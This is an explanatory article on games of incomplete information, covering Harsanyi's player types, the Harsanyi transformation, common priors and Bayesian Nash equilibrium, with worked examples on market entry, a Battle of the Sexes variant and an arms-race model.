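# Incomplete Information and Player Types: Choosing Actions When Others' Payoffs Are Unknown

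## What is incomplete information, and why was it hard to analyse?

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions in which each participant's result depends on the others' choices as well as its own. Competing firms face such decisions when they set prices, as do bidders at an auction. A game has *incomplete information* when some participant does not know a feature of the game itself, usually what another participant wants. For example, a bidder may know what a painting is worth to her but can only guess what it is worth to another bidder. Karl-Göran Mäler, in the *Award ceremony speech* for the 1994 Nobel Prize in economics, gave the example of a government that wants to deregulate a firm whose costs are known only to its managers.

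In many real bargains and conflicts, people don't know each other's payoffs. Yet for its first two decades, game theory dealt almost entirely with games in which the players all know what the others want. John Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, called this "a major analytical deficiency" and proposed what has since become the standard way around it. The difficulty is easiest to see by comparison with a game of complete information.

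### A small game with known payoffs

Two firms, A and B, must each decide whether to build a plant in a town with enough customers for only one. They decide at the same moment, and neither can back out afterwards. A firm gains 3 if it builds alone, loses 1 if both build, and gets 0 if it stays out. In the table, A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B builds | B stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **A builds** | −1, −1 | 3, 0 |
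| **A stays out** | 0, 3 | 0, 0 |

The firms are the *players*. A *strategy* is a plan for what a player will do in every situation it may face. Each firm here moves once, without seeing the other's move, so its only strategies are "build" and "stay out". A player's *payoff function*, or utility function, gives each combination of actions its value to that player. The table shows both firms' payoff functions in full.

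A *best response* is a strategy that does at least as well as any other, given the other players' strategies. A's best response is to stay out if B builds, because a payoff of 0 is better than −1, and to build if B stays out. A *Nash equilibrium*, named after the mathematician John Nash, is a combination of strategies in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others', so no player can gain by changing strategy alone. One Nash equilibrium here is for A to build and B to stay out, and another is for B to build and A to stay out.

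There is another, which involves chance. A *mixed strategy* assigns probabilities to a player's plans and leaves the choice to a random device. Suppose B builds with probability p. Building then gives A an expected payoff (the average of the possible payoffs, weighted by their probabilities) of

−1 × p + 3 × (1 − p) = 3 − 4p,

while staying out gives 0. The two are equal at p = 3/4. So if each firm builds with probability 3/4, neither can do better with any other plan, and the pair of mixed strategies is an equilibrium. The same sum gives A a rule of thumb: build if the chance that B builds is below 3/4, stay out if it is above.

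Mixed strategies matter because some games have no equilibrium without them. In his thesis, Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one equilibrium if mixed strategies are allowed (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994, *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory*).

These calculations all used both firms' payoffs. Nash gave two accounts of how players might reach an equilibrium. In the one that became standard, rational players who know the full structure of the game work out what to do and then play once. In the other, which appears in his unpublished thesis, large populations play the same game repeatedly, and participants learn from experience which strategies yield higher payoffs, without having to know anyone's payoff function. Two firms that meet only once cannot learn this way, so they have to reason their way to a choice, which requires knowing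 both firms' payoffs.

A game has *complete information* when its structure, including the payoffs, is common knowledge. A fact is *common knowledge* when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. This requires more than each player knowing the payoffs. Suppose firms A and B have each secretly seen the other's accounts. Each now knows both firms' payoffs, but B does not know that A knows them, and may plan as if A did not. Reading both sets of accounts aloud to the two firms in one room would make the payoffs common knowledge.

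### Incomplete and imperfect information

In a game of incomplete information, players do not know the game itself. Poker has complete information because everyone knows the rules, the deck and the stakes, even though no player sees the others' cards. It has *imperfect information*, which means that some earlier move, by a player or by chance (here the deal), is hidden from at least one player. Slides from MIT distinguish these kinds of games by what is common knowledge. In chess, everything is common knowledge, including all the previous moves. In a game of complete but imperfect information, the structure of the game is common knowledge. With incomplete information, the analyst cannot assume that anything is.

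Harsanyi warned against confusing incomplete information with imperfect information, which theorists had already discussed extensively while hardly discussing incomplete information. In his example, two firms compete on price, and neither has precise information about the other's costs and financial resources. Each firm knows which prices and outputs its rival can choose, but not what profit or loss the rival would make from them, so it does not know the rival's payoff function. In a more realistic version, each firm has some information about the other, perhaps a rough estimate of its costs, but does not know how good the other's information about it is. Each firm is then uncertain about both the other's costs and the other's knowledge, and the uncertainty about knowledge causes most of the difficulty.

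### Reducing ignorance to payoffs

A player may of course be unsure of many other things besides a rival's costs. Harsanyi sorted the possibilities into three main sources:

- **Outcomes.** The players may not know what physical result a combination of strategies will produce.
- **Utilities.** They may not know how much a player values a given result. If the results are sums of money, everyone can assume that each player prefers more to less, but not how much risk a player would run to get more.
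- **Available strategies.** They may not know what a player is able to do.

The borders between these kinds of uncertainty depend partly on how the game is described. In Harsanyi's military example, one side does not know how many firearms of a certain quality the enemy has. If a strategy means "fire half of the guns", that side knows the enemy's options but not how much destruction they would cause. If it means "fire five hundred guns", that side does not know whether the enemy has that option.

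Harsanyi argued that all three come down to ignorance of payoff functions. For outcomes and utilities this is nearly a matter of definition. Write Y for the rule that turns a combination of strategies s into a physical outcome, and X for the rule that turns an outcome into its value for some player. The player's payoff function U applies one rule after the other:

U(s) = X(Y(s)).

Anyone unsure of Y or of X is in general unsure of U.

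An analyst can include every conceivable strategy in the game and treat doubts about whether a player can use one as doubts about its payoff. Suppose A doubts whether B has the capital to build a plant. A can just as well assume that B is able to build, but be unsure whether building would give B a payoff of 3 or −1,000. B's behaviour is the same either way, because a player will not use a strategy that would ruin them, just as they will not use one that is unavailable. The same method covers doubts about what a rival has found out. If A does not know whether B has read a market survey, A does not know whether B can follow the plan "build if the survey is favourable, otherwise stay out", which is again a doubt about B's available strategies.

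The reduction requires Harsanyi to assume that every player knows the full list of strategies, including any that only one player thinks conceivable. It allows for a player who doubts whether a move is open to a rival, but not for one who has never thought of that move.

### Probabilities and Bayes' rule

With the problem narrowed to unknown payoff functions, an obvious approach is to treat a rival's payoffs like tomorrow's weather, assign probabilities to the possibilities, and choose the action with the highest expected payoff. Harsanyi assumed that players behave this way and called the assumption the Bayesian hypothesis. The probabilities are subjective, meaning they describe a player's own degrees of belief, as its choices would reveal them, and need not match any long-run frequency.

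New evidence changes such beliefs, and *Bayes' rule* gives the size of the change. Return to the plant game and suppose that B may have either high costs, with the payoffs in the table, or low costs, which add 2 to whatever it earns by building. A low-cost B gets 1 if both firms build and 5 if it builds alone, so it will build whatever A does. A itself has high costs. From its knowledge of the trade, A puts the probability that B has low costs at 20%. It also thinks that a low-cost firm would cut its prices this year with probability 80%, and a high-cost firm with probability 10%. Then B cuts its prices. Bayes' rule divides the probability of "low costs and a price cut" by the total probability of a price cut:

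P(low | cut) = (0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.16 / 0.24 = 2/3.

The price cut has raised A's belief from one in five to two in three.

A should build if the probability that B builds is below 3/4. A low-cost B certainly builds, which contributes 2/3 to that probability, so A's decision depends on what a high-cost B would do. A should build if it thinks a high-cost B would build with probability below 1/4, and stay out if it thinks the probability is higher. But a high-cost B faces exactly A's problem. Its choice depends on whether it expects A to build, and so on what it believes about A's costs. The comparison with the weather fails here because the weather does not depend on beliefs about A.

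### The regress of expectations

Harsanyi called player 1's belief about player 2's payoff function a *first-order expectation*. Player 1's belief about player 2's first-order expectation is a *second-order expectation*. A *third-order expectation* is player 1's belief about player 2's second-order expectation, which is what player 2 thinks player 1 believes about player 2's payoffs. The sequence continues forever, and Harsanyi blamed this apparent regress for the lack of progress on games with incomplete information.

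In the plant game, the higher layers of belief can still matter. Suppose A has high costs throughout and, for simplicity, that every belief is a certainty.

| What A believes about B | What A expects B to do | A's best response |
|---|---|---|
| B has low costs | Build | Stay out |
| B has high costs, and thinks that A has low costs | Stay out | Build |
| B has high costs and thinks that A does too, but thinks that A takes B for a low-cost firm | Build | Stay out |

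In the last row, B reasons that A will stay out because A expects a low-cost rival to build. B therefore builds, and A, foreseeing this, should stay out. Adding another layer of belief reverses the answer again. Suppose A believes B is sure that A expects B to stay out. A then predicts that B will expect A to build and will stay out, so A should build. The second and third rows differ only in beliefs about beliefs, since both firms' costs and A's opinion of B's costs are the same in each.

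Some games don't depend on every layer of beliefs about beliefs. If a firm is sure that its rival has low costs, for example, it can ignore the rival's beliefs, because a low-cost firm builds regardless of its beliefs. But analysts have no general rule for deciding at which layer they can safely stop.

Writing out all the layers is impractical even in the simplest case, with two firms, A and B, and two possible levels of cost. A's first-order belief is a single number, the probability that B has low costs. B's corresponding belief about A could be any number from 0 to 1, so A's second-order belief has to be a probability distribution over that range. The third-order belief is a distribution over all such distributions. The number of beliefs also grows with the number of players. By Harsanyi's count, each of n players needs n − 1 first-order expectations and (n − 1)² second-order ones, or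 9 and 81 with ten players. Distributions over distributions also raise mathematical problems. Harsanyi credited Robert Aumann, a mathematician at the Hebrew University, with showing that these could be overcome, but thought that any such model would still be "extremely complicated and cumbersome".

### How Harsanyi came to the problem

Harsanyi had worked on the problem for a decade. Yale's Cowles Foundation issued his *Bargaining in Ignorance of the Opponents' Utility Function* as a discussion paper in December 1957, and the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* published his article under almost the same title in 1962. The 1967 paper cites that article for the regress. Harsanyi presented the new theory at a conference in Princeton in April 1965, revised it after discussions with Aumann, Michael Maschler and Reinhard Selten at a workshop in Jerusalem that autumn, and published it in three parts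 in 1967 and 1968.

The theory began before Harsanyi's work on Cold War arms control, a field in which negotiators seldom know what the other side wants. He advised the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency through Mathematica, a Princeton consulting company. The biographical entry *Harsanyi, John Charles* dates this work to 1966–68, after the first version of the theory, and describes the theory as a help to the arms-control project. Harold Kuhn, who hired him, said in the seminar by Kuhn and colleagues that he did so in "the early sixties", which is still later than the 1957 discussion paper.

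In 1994 Harsanyi shared the Nobel Prize in economics with Nash and Selten. Mäler said at the ceremony that game theorists had thought the difficulty of analysing incomplete information was insurmountable until Harsanyi's articles appeared.

Harsanyi proposed giving each player a "type", which specifies that player's payoffs and beliefs. Before play begins, the types are drawn at random with probabilities that all the players know, and each player learns only their own type. Not knowing what the others want can then be treated as not knowing the result of an earlier chance move, like the deal in poker, and game theorists already knew how to analyse games of that kind.

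## How do player types make such a game solvable?

Harsanyi's construction begins by listing, for each player, everything that player knows that at least one other player does not. He called this list the player's *attribute vector*, or information vector. A firm's vector might include its costs, its cash reserves and what it has learned about its rival.

In the vector c = (a, b), the component a holds what the player privately knows about payoffs, whether its own or someone else's. The component b holds whatever the others do not know about the player's beliefs, such as the probability it assigns to a rival having low costs.

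Some facts appear in nobody's vector because nobody knows them. For example, both firms in the plant game may be unsure how fast the town will grow. Harsanyi removed such facts by replacing each payoff with its expected value over the possible growth rates, using the player's own probabilities, so that only private information remained.

A *type* is one possible value of the attribute vector. If B's costs may be high or low, and B may be optimistic or pessimistic about A's costs, B has four possible types. Two firms with the same costs are different types if they hold different beliefs.

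### Letting chance draw the types

This description reorganises what the players don't know, but it doesn't make the game solvable. Harsanyi did that by building a second game, which has the same strategies and payoff functions but starts with a random draw of types. The players know the probability of each combination of types, but each player sees only their own type.

In Harsanyi's example of two firms competing on price, the lottery consists of four random events. Two determine the firms' costs and finances, one for each firm, and the other two determine how much each firm learns about its rival. Each firm sees the results of the two events that concern its own finances and knowledge.

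Every player in this second game knows how the lottery works and the payoffs from each combination of types and actions. But they haven't seen which types the lottery gave the other players, as poker players haven't seen each other's cards. So a game of incomplete information has become one of complete but imperfect information. Game theorists call this change the *Harsanyi transformation*, and the new game a *Bayesian game*.

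The probabilities in the lottery are the *prior*. It is a *common prior* when all the players' beliefs about types derive from it. Suppose that in the plant game either firm may have low or high costs, with these probabilities:

| | B has low costs | B has high costs |
|---|---|---|
| **A has low costs** | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| **A has high costs** | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The costs are correlated, perhaps because both firms buy from the same suppliers, so a firm that knows its own costs learns something about its rival's. If A has high costs, only the bottom row is possible, and the probability that B has low costs is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.4) = 0.2. If A has low costs, the probability is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. These are A's *interim beliefs*, its beliefs about the other player's type once it knows its own. A low-cost B assigns probability 3/4 to A having low costs, and a high-cost B assigns probability 1/3.

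The table also gives every higher layer of belief. In its second-order belief, a high-cost A assigns probability 0.2 to facing a low-cost B, who would put the chance that A has low costs at 3/4, and probability 0.8 to facing a high-cost B, who would put that chance at 1/3. Anyone can calculate the third layer, or the hundredth, by going back and forth between the rows and columns. The regress remains, but four numbers determine all of it, so nobody has to specify it layer by layer.

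### When the two games are equivalent

The new game is useful only if players would behave in it as they would in the original. Harsanyi called the two games *Bayes-equivalent* if they have the same strategies and possible types, the same payoff functions, and the same beliefs. The condition on beliefs is the hardest to meet. It requires each type's subjective probabilities for the other players' types in the original game to equal the conditional probabilities calculated from the prior using Bayes' rule.

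Harsanyi then postulated that a player would follow the same decision rule in both games. He argued that a player who maximises expected payoff treats a personal estimate of 20% exactly like a known 20% chance in a lottery, so the player makes the same choice in both games if all the numbers agree.

Harsanyi described the original game from one player's viewpoint, using that player's assumptions about what everyone knows and believes. The equivalence therefore holds for that player, and it extends to the others only if the games also match under their assumptions.

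The other qualification is that a suitable prior may not exist. Suppose that in the plant game a high-cost B thought A equally likely to have low or high costs, while all the other beliefs stayed the same. Those other beliefs, held by both types of A and by a low-cost B, already fix the proportions in the table, with 0.2 and 0.4 in the right-hand column. A high-cost B must then assign a probability of 1/3 to A having low costs, so no prior fits both the belief of 1/2 and the others. Where a prior does exist, it is essentially unique, in that the analyst can use any prior that fits the beliefs. Real players' beliefs may or may not fit a single prior.

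### A lottery or a population

Harsanyi offered a second reading of the lottery, because a firm does not start without costs and then receive them at random. In this reading, the lottery draws the players themselves. There is a population of possible A's and a population of possible B's, each containing firms with various costs, resources and states of information. The lottery picks one firm from each, and the prior gives the probability of every pairing. If types are correlated, as in the table above, the two firms must be drawn together, since separate draws would make their costs independent.

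Harsanyi thought this version better described how such situations arise. It shows the social process that produced the players as it would look to an outside observer who knew only what all the players know. This observer would not know what costs the two actual firms have, but would know how often each combination of costs occurs.

The population version technically violates the formal definition of a game, which requires the players' identities to be fixed before the first move. The lottery version avoids this problem because the same players are present throughout, but it requires a fictional moment when a player exists without yet knowing its own type.

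Reinhard Selten suggested treating every type as a separate player, so that each player knows its own attributes from the start. All of them choose strategies, and then a lottery selects one type of each original player to be active. The rest receive nothing. If A and B each have two types, the game has four players, two of whom become active. Harsanyi regarded this and the other versions of the game as essentially equivalent because they give the players the same information and the same payoffs, apart from a scaling factor in Selten's version that does not affect anyone's choice.

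### The formal definition

A Bayesian game consists of

- a set of players, numbered 1 to n;
- for each player i, a set of actions Aᵢ;
- for each player i, a set of types Tᵢ;
- a prior P, which gives the probability of every combination of types t = (t₁, …, tₙ);
- for each player i, a payoff function uᵢ(a, t), which depends on everyone's actions a and may depend on everyone's types t.

Slantchev (2008), in *Game Theory*, has the players choose their actions simultaneously after the draw of types.

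Osborne (2000), in *An Introduction to Game Theory*, builds the same kind of model from *states*, each a full description of the players' preferences and information. Each player receives a signal that depends on the state, and that signal is the player's type. The two descriptions are largely interchangeable, though the definition in *ECO2030* (Osborne, 2018) is more general because it allows each player to have its own prior.

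A strategy in a Bayesian game is a rule sᵢ that gives an action sᵢ(tᵢ) for each of player i's types. "Build if costs are low, otherwise stay out" is an example. Write t₋ᵢ for the types of all players except i. Player i's interim belief is

P(t₋ᵢ | tᵢ) = P(tᵢ, t₋ᵢ) / P(tᵢ),

where P(tᵢ) is the total probability of all combinations in which player i has type tᵢ. This is the calculation that turned the bottom row of the table into a belief of 0.2.

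The *interim expected payoff* of an action aᵢ to type tᵢ is the average of its payoffs against all the types that the others might be, each doing what its plan prescribes:

Uᵢ(aᵢ | tᵢ) = Σ P(t₋ᵢ | tᵢ) × uᵢ(aᵢ, s₋ᵢ(t₋ᵢ); tᵢ, t₋ᵢ),

where the sum runs over all possible t₋ᵢ, and s₋ᵢ(t₋ᵢ) is the list of the other players' actions when they have those types. A *Bayesian Nash equilibrium* is a set of plans, one for each player, in which the action prescribed for every type of every player gives that type the highest interim expected payoff available, given the others' plans. A type may also randomise, provided that each action it might take gives the highest payoff.

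Harsanyi (1968) showed in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players Part II* that any Nash equilibrium of the Bayesian game gives a Nash equilibrium of the original game of incomplete information, and vice versa. An analyst can therefore solve the Bayesian game with known methods and apply the solution to the original game.

With the prior above, the plant game has an equilibrium in which A builds whatever its costs and B builds only if its costs are low. A low-cost firm gains from building in every case, so only the high-cost types need checking. A high-cost A meets a rival that builds with probability 0.2, so building gives it

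0.2 × (−1) + 0.8 × 3 = 2.2,

compared with 0 for staying out. A high-cost B knows that A will build whatever its type, so building would give it −1, and it stays out. There is another equilibrium with the roles reversed. In a third, the high-cost types randomise, with A building with probability 5/8 and B with probability 11/16. Each of them then expects its rival to build with probability 3/4, the value at which building and staying out are equally good.

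### Before, during and after the draw

Game theorists distinguish three stages by how much the players know. At the *ex ante* stage, no player knows any type, including their own. At the *interim* stage, each player knows only their own type. At the *ex post* stage, every player knows everyone's type.

In the equilibrium where A always builds, a high-cost A expects 2.2 at the interim stage, as calculated, and a low-cost A expects 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 5 = 2.6. Each type has probability 1/2, so A expects 2.4 ex ante. Ex post, a high-cost A may discover that B had low costs and that both firms have built. It then loses 1 and would have done better to stay out. The equilibrium still holds, because it requires only that each type do as well as it can with what it knows when it acts.

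Players act at the interim stage, but an analyst can also find equilibria by comparing complete plans ex ante. The two methods give the same answer as long as every type has positive probability. A's ex ante payoff is half its payoff as a low-cost firm plus half its payoff as a high-cost firm. Changing the high-cost type's action does not affect the low-cost term, so A maximizes the sum exactly when it maximizes each term. The methods can differ when a type has probability zero, because a bad choice by that type does not lower the ex ante payoff.

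The course notes *Bayesian Games* work through both methods and point out that the ex ante method is harder to use in practice because the number of plans grows exponentially with the number of types. A player with two actions and ten types has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 plans, whereas the interim method involves ten separate choices between two actions.

Harsanyi also warned against relying on the ex ante description when players can make binding agreements. Before learning its type, a player might agree to do badly as one type in exchange for doing very well as another. Once it knows that it is the type that would do badly, it has no reason to agree. Harsanyi described Bayesian games as games with "delayed commitment", because players can commit only after they know their types. To reflect this, he recommended what he called the semi-normal form, which combines complete plans with interim payoffs.

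### Why plan for types a player is not?

A firm that knows its costs are high does not have to plan for having low costs. Osborne says the same of a player who knows her own preferences: "She does not have to do so!" But the analyst needs the firm's plan for both cases, because the other players do not know which type they face.

In the plant game, a high-cost B has to estimate the chance that A will build, which depends on what a low-cost A and a high-cost A would each do. A in turn has to predict B's decision. So even when A's costs are high, what A would have done with low costs affects B's choice, and therefore A's own. Slantchev says that the strategy of the type that does not exist represents the other player's expectations.

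A plan of this kind can be seen as one player's set of instructions, made before the draw, or as the separate decisions of several agents, one of whom is selected by chance. Slantchev observed that the separate agents might disagree about what the opponent will do, while a single planner would make one prediction and use it for every type. In a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, each type's action is a best response to the plans the others actually follow, so all of a player's types share the same correct prediction of those plans. They may still differ in how likely they think each type of opponent is.

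Treating types as separate agents, as Selten did, also shows why an equilibrium exists. If there are finitely many players, types and actions, the agents play an ordinary finite game. Nash's theorem guarantees that this game has at least one equilibrium, possibly in mixed strategies. The equilibrium gives every type a best response, either an action or a randomisation over actions, so it is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium of the original game. Games with infinitely many types or actions need further conditions to guarantee an equilibrium.

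### A full example: to meet or to avoid

Osborne's example is a variant of the Battle of the Sexes, a standard game about two people who want to spend an evening together but disagree about where. Each player separately chooses a Bach concert or a Stravinsky concert. Player 1 prefers Bach and wants to meet player 2, but she does not know whether he wants to meet her or avoid her. He prefers Stravinsky in both cases, and the probability that he wants to meet her is p.

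If player 2 wants to meet, the payoffs are as follows, with player 1's first:

| | 2 at Bach | 2 at Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **1 at Bach** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **1 at Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

If he wants to avoid her, they are:

| | 2 at Bach | 2 at Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **1 at Bach** | 2, 0 | 0, 2 |
| **1 at Stravinsky** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Player 1 has one type, and player 2 has two, which we can call the meeter and the avoider. Osborne and Slantchev both solved the game for p = 1/2, and the same steps work for any p.

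Player 2's choice depends on his type and on the probability x that player 1 goes to Bach. The meeter expects a payoff of x from Bach and 2(1 − x) from Stravinsky, so he goes to Bach if x is above 2/3 and to Stravinsky if it is below. The avoider expects 1 − x from Bach, since he enjoys it only if player 1 is elsewhere, and 2x from Stravinsky. He goes to Bach if x is below 1/3 and to Stravinsky if it is above.

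Player 1's payoff depends on where player 2 goes, not on his type. If y is the overall probability that he goes to Bach, her expected payoff is 2y from Bach and 1 − y from Stravinsky. She goes to Bach if y is above 1/3 and to Stravinsky if it is below.

We start with the equilibria in which nobody randomises. If player 1 goes to Bach, the meeter also goes there and the avoider goes to Stravinsky, so y = p. Bach is then a best response for her if p is at least 1/3. If she goes to Stravinsky, the meeter also goes there and the avoider goes to Bach, so y = 1 − p. Stravinsky is then a best response for her if 1 − p is at most 1/3, which means p is at least 2/3.

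There is therefore no pure equilibrium when p < 1/3, one when 1/3 ≤ p < 2/3, and two when p ≥ 2/3. Osborne (2023) works out the case p = 1/2 in *Solution manual for An Introduction to Game Theory*. In that case, player 1 cannot choose Stravinsky in a pure equilibrium, because her expected payoff would be 1/2 and switching to Bach would raise it to 1.

For player 1 to randomise she must be indifferent, which requires y = 1/3. When x lies strictly between 1/3 and 2/3, both types of player 2 go to Stravinsky and y is 0, so such values of x are impossible. Apart from borderline cases, that leaves two possibilities:

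- **x = 2/3.** The meeter is indifferent and the avoider goes to Stravinsky. If the meeter goes to Bach with probability q, then y = pq, and y = 1/3 requires q = 1/(3p). This is a valid probability only if p is at least 1/3.
- **x = 1/3.** The avoider is indifferent and the meeter goes to Stravinsky. If the avoider goes to Bach with probability r, then y = (1 − p)r, and y = 1/3 requires r = 1/(3(1 − p)). This is valid only if p is at most 2/3.

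The full list of equilibria is:

| Values of p | Player 1 | Meeter | Avoider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 or more | Bach | Bach | Stravinsky |
| 2/3 or more | Stravinsky | Stravinsky | Bach |
| 1/3 or more | Bach with probability 2/3 | Bach with probability 1/(3p) | Stravinsky |
| 2/3 or less | Bach with probability 1/3 | Stravinsky | Bach with probability 1/(3(1 − p)) |

At exactly p = 1/3 or p = 2/3, player 1 is also indifferent in one of the pure equilibria, so there is a range of further equilibria that differ only in how she randomises. At p = 1/2 the table gives one pure equilibrium and two mixed ones. In each mixed equilibrium, the type that randomises goes to Bach with probability 2/3.

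When p is below 1/3, only the last row remains. Player 2 is then probably an avoider. If he could predict where player 1 would go, he would go elsewhere, and she would want to follow. For example, when p = 1/4, she goes to Bach with probability 1/3, the meeter goes to Stravinsky, and the avoider goes to Bach with probability 4/9. Player 2 therefore goes to Bach with overall probability 3/4 × 4/9 = 1/3, so player 1 expects 2/3 from either concert. The avoider also expects 2/3 from either, and the meeter strictly prefers Stravinsky, with 4/3 against 1/3, so nobody can gain by changing plan.

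When p is above 2/3, the game resembles the ordinary Battle of the Sexes, in which both players want to meet and can do so at either concert. The theory does not determine which equilibrium the players will reach. Player 1 expects 2p in the first row and p in the second, so she would rather they both expected Bach.

Osborne also considered a version in which each player is unsure about the other. Player 1 wants to meet with probability 2/3 and player 2 with probability 1/2. A player 1 who wants to avoid player 2 gets 2 from Bach and 1 from Stravinsky if they attend different concerts, and 0 if they attend the same one. There are now four combinations of types. The common prior in Osborne's lecture slides gives probability 1/3 to each of the two in which player 1 wants to meet, and 1/6 to each of the others.

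In one equilibrium, much as before, player 1 goes to Bach whatever her type, while player 2 goes to Bach if he wants to meet her and to Stravinsky if he wants to avoid her. There is now also a pure equilibrium in which player 2 always goes to Stravinsky, while player 1 goes there if she wants to meet him and to Bach if she wants to avoid him. This was not an equilibrium at p = 1/2 when player 2 was certain that player 1 wanted to meet him, because a player 2 who wanted to avoid her would have expected her at Stravinsky and gone to Bach. Now he thinks there is a 1/3 chance that she wants to avoid him and will be at Bach. His expected payoff is 2 × 1/3 = 2/3 from Stravinsky and 1 × 2/3 = 2/3 from Bach, so he has no reason to switch.

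## How does not knowing another player's payoffs change the best action?

A player who knows a rival's payoffs can often work out what the rival will do and respond to that. Without that knowledge, the player must choose an action that does well on average against everything the rival might do. This average is easy to calculate when the rival's action depends only on its type, but harder when the rival is also trying to guess what the player will do.

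### A threshold for entry

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, analysed a firm that is thinking of entering a monopolist's market. The firm gets 0 if it stays out, b if it enters and the monopolist gives way, and b − 1 if it enters and the monopolist fights, where b lies between 0 and 1. A "weak" monopolist loses 1 by fighting and nothing by giving way. For a "strong" monopolist it is the other way round. A weak monopolist therefore gives way to an entrant, and a strong one fights. (Their main interest was a monopolist that meets many entrants in turn and can build a reputation, but one entrant is enough here.)

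If p is the probability that the monopolist is strong, entry gives the firm an average of

p(b − 1) + (1 − p)b = b − p,

so it should enter if p is below b and stay out if p is above b.

Suppose b is 0.3 and p is 0.4. The monopolist is probably weak, but the firm should still stay out, because entry would lose 0.1 on average. If the firm could see the monopolist's type, it would enter only in the 60% of cases where the monopolist is weak and gain 0.3 each time, so not knowing the type lowers its average payoff by 0.18. A weak monopolist benefits from the firm's ignorance because it keeps its market without having to fight.

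Any bet of this kind, which gains G if it succeeds and loses L if it fails, is worth taking when the probability of failure is below G/(G + L). In the plant game, building alone gains 3 and building together loses 1, which gives the 3/4 found earlier. In an example from the University of Helsinki's lecture slides *Non-co-operative game theory* (2015), an entrant gains 1 if the incumbent leaves its business as it is and loses 1 if the incumbent expands. A low-cost incumbent always expands and a high-cost one never does, so entry is worthwhile when the probability of low costs is below 1/2. The slides put that probability at 2/3, so entry would lose 1/3 on average.

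A firm deciding whether to enter needs to know how likely the monopolist is to fight, not how much the monopolist would gain by fighting. If the firm plans for a monopolist with average payoffs, it can enter when it should stay out, or stay out when it should enter. Suppose the weak type gains −1 from fighting instead of giving way, and the strong type gains +1. With p at 0.4, the average gain is −0.2. A monopolist with that payoff would give way, so the firm would enter, and would lose money on average. Now suppose that only one monopolist in ten is strong, but that a strong one gains 100 from fighting. The average gain is then 9.1, and a monopolist with that payoff would fight, so the firm would stay out. Yet entry is a good bet, because nine monopolists in ten give way.

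### When both sides are guessing

In 1960 the economist Thomas Schelling described a harder case, in which a householder goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would like the burglar to leave quietly, but either may shoot for fear that the other is about to, and each knows that the other has this fear.

Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, turned Schelling's story into a Bayesian game. Two countries decide at the same moment whether to build new weapons. One country's payoffs are:

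| | Other country arms | Other country does not arm |
|---|---|---|
| **Arm** | −c | μ − c |
| **Do not arm** | −d | 0 |

c is the cost of arming, d is the harm a country suffers if it is unarmed and its rival is armed, and μ is the advantage of being the only one armed. The model covers cases where μ is small. Each country knows its own cost, which is its type, but not the other's. The two costs are independent draws from the same distribution.

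A country whose cost is below μ is a *dominant-strategy type* because it prefers to arm whether or not its rival does. A country whose cost is between μ and d wants to do the same as its rival, and its favorite outcome is that neither arms. If both countries were known to have costs in that range, neither arming and both arming would each be a Nash equilibrium.

To see what private costs change, let q be the probability that the other country arms. Arming then gives

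q × (−c) + (1 − q)(μ − c) = (1 − q)μ − c,

and not arming gives −qd. So a country should arm if

c ≤ qd + (1 − q)μ.

Because the costs are independent, every type has the same belief q, so the right-hand side is the same for all of them. The best plan is therefore a *cutoff strategy*, in which types with costs up to some level arm and the rest do not.

If costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with μ = 0.05 and d = 1.2, types with costs below 0.05 arm whatever the rival does, so each country knows its rival will arm with probability at least 5%. Putting q = 0.05 into the rule gives 0.05 × 1.2 + 0.95 × 0.05 ≈ 0.11, so types with costs up to 0.11 should arm too. That raises the probability to at least 11%, which raises the cutoff again. The table shows this process for two values of d.

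| Rounds of reasoning | Cutoff if d = 1.2 | Cutoff if d = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| 6 | 0.55 | 0.17 |
| 9 | above 1 | 0.19 |

With d = 1.2, the cutoff passes 1 in the ninth round, and every type arms. With d = 0.8, it levels off at 0.20, because applying the rule to 0.20 gives 0.20 again (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.20). One country in five then arms. The rounds are steps in each country's reasoning, all completed before any country arms.

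When d = 1.2, neither country is a dominant-strategy type in about 90% of pairings (0.95 × 0.95), and both would be happiest if neither armed. They both arm anyway, and each incurs its cost for no advantage. Making the aggressive types rarer does not prevent this. If only one type in a thousand has a dominant strategy (μ = 0.001), the cutoff still passes 1, but after 29 rounds instead of nine.

### What stops the spiral?

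Baliga and Sjöström assume that even the highest possible cost is below d, so that arming is always the best response to a rival that is sure to arm. (The case d = 0.8 is outside their model, because countries with costs above 0.8 would never arm.) Under that assumption, "everyone arms" is always an equilibrium. They proved that it is the only one, however small μ is, if the distribution of costs satisfies what they call the multiplier condition:

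F(c) × d ≥ c for every possible cost c,

where F(c) is the share of types with costs of c or less. The left-hand side is the loss that a country of cost c expects from staying unarmed if every type with a lower cost arms. If this loss is at least as large as the cost of arming, the country joins in, and so does the next type up. The result does not even require the countries to expect an equilibrium. Each round only rules out an action that would be a mistake for that type given the earlier rounds.

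A uniform distribution always meets the condition when d is above the highest cost. A distribution in which low costs are rare may not. Suppose F(c) = c², with costs between 0 and 1 and d and μ at 1.2 and 0.05. Only 0.25% of types now have a dominant strategy, and few types have costs just above theirs. A cutoff of c is an equilibrium if

c = c² × 1.2 + (1 − c²) × 0.05,

which has solutions at about 0.053 and 0.816. At the lower one, just 0.28% of countries arm. The spiral starts and almost immediately runs out of types to recruit. "Everyone arms" is still an equilibrium too, but now a peaceful one exists beside it.

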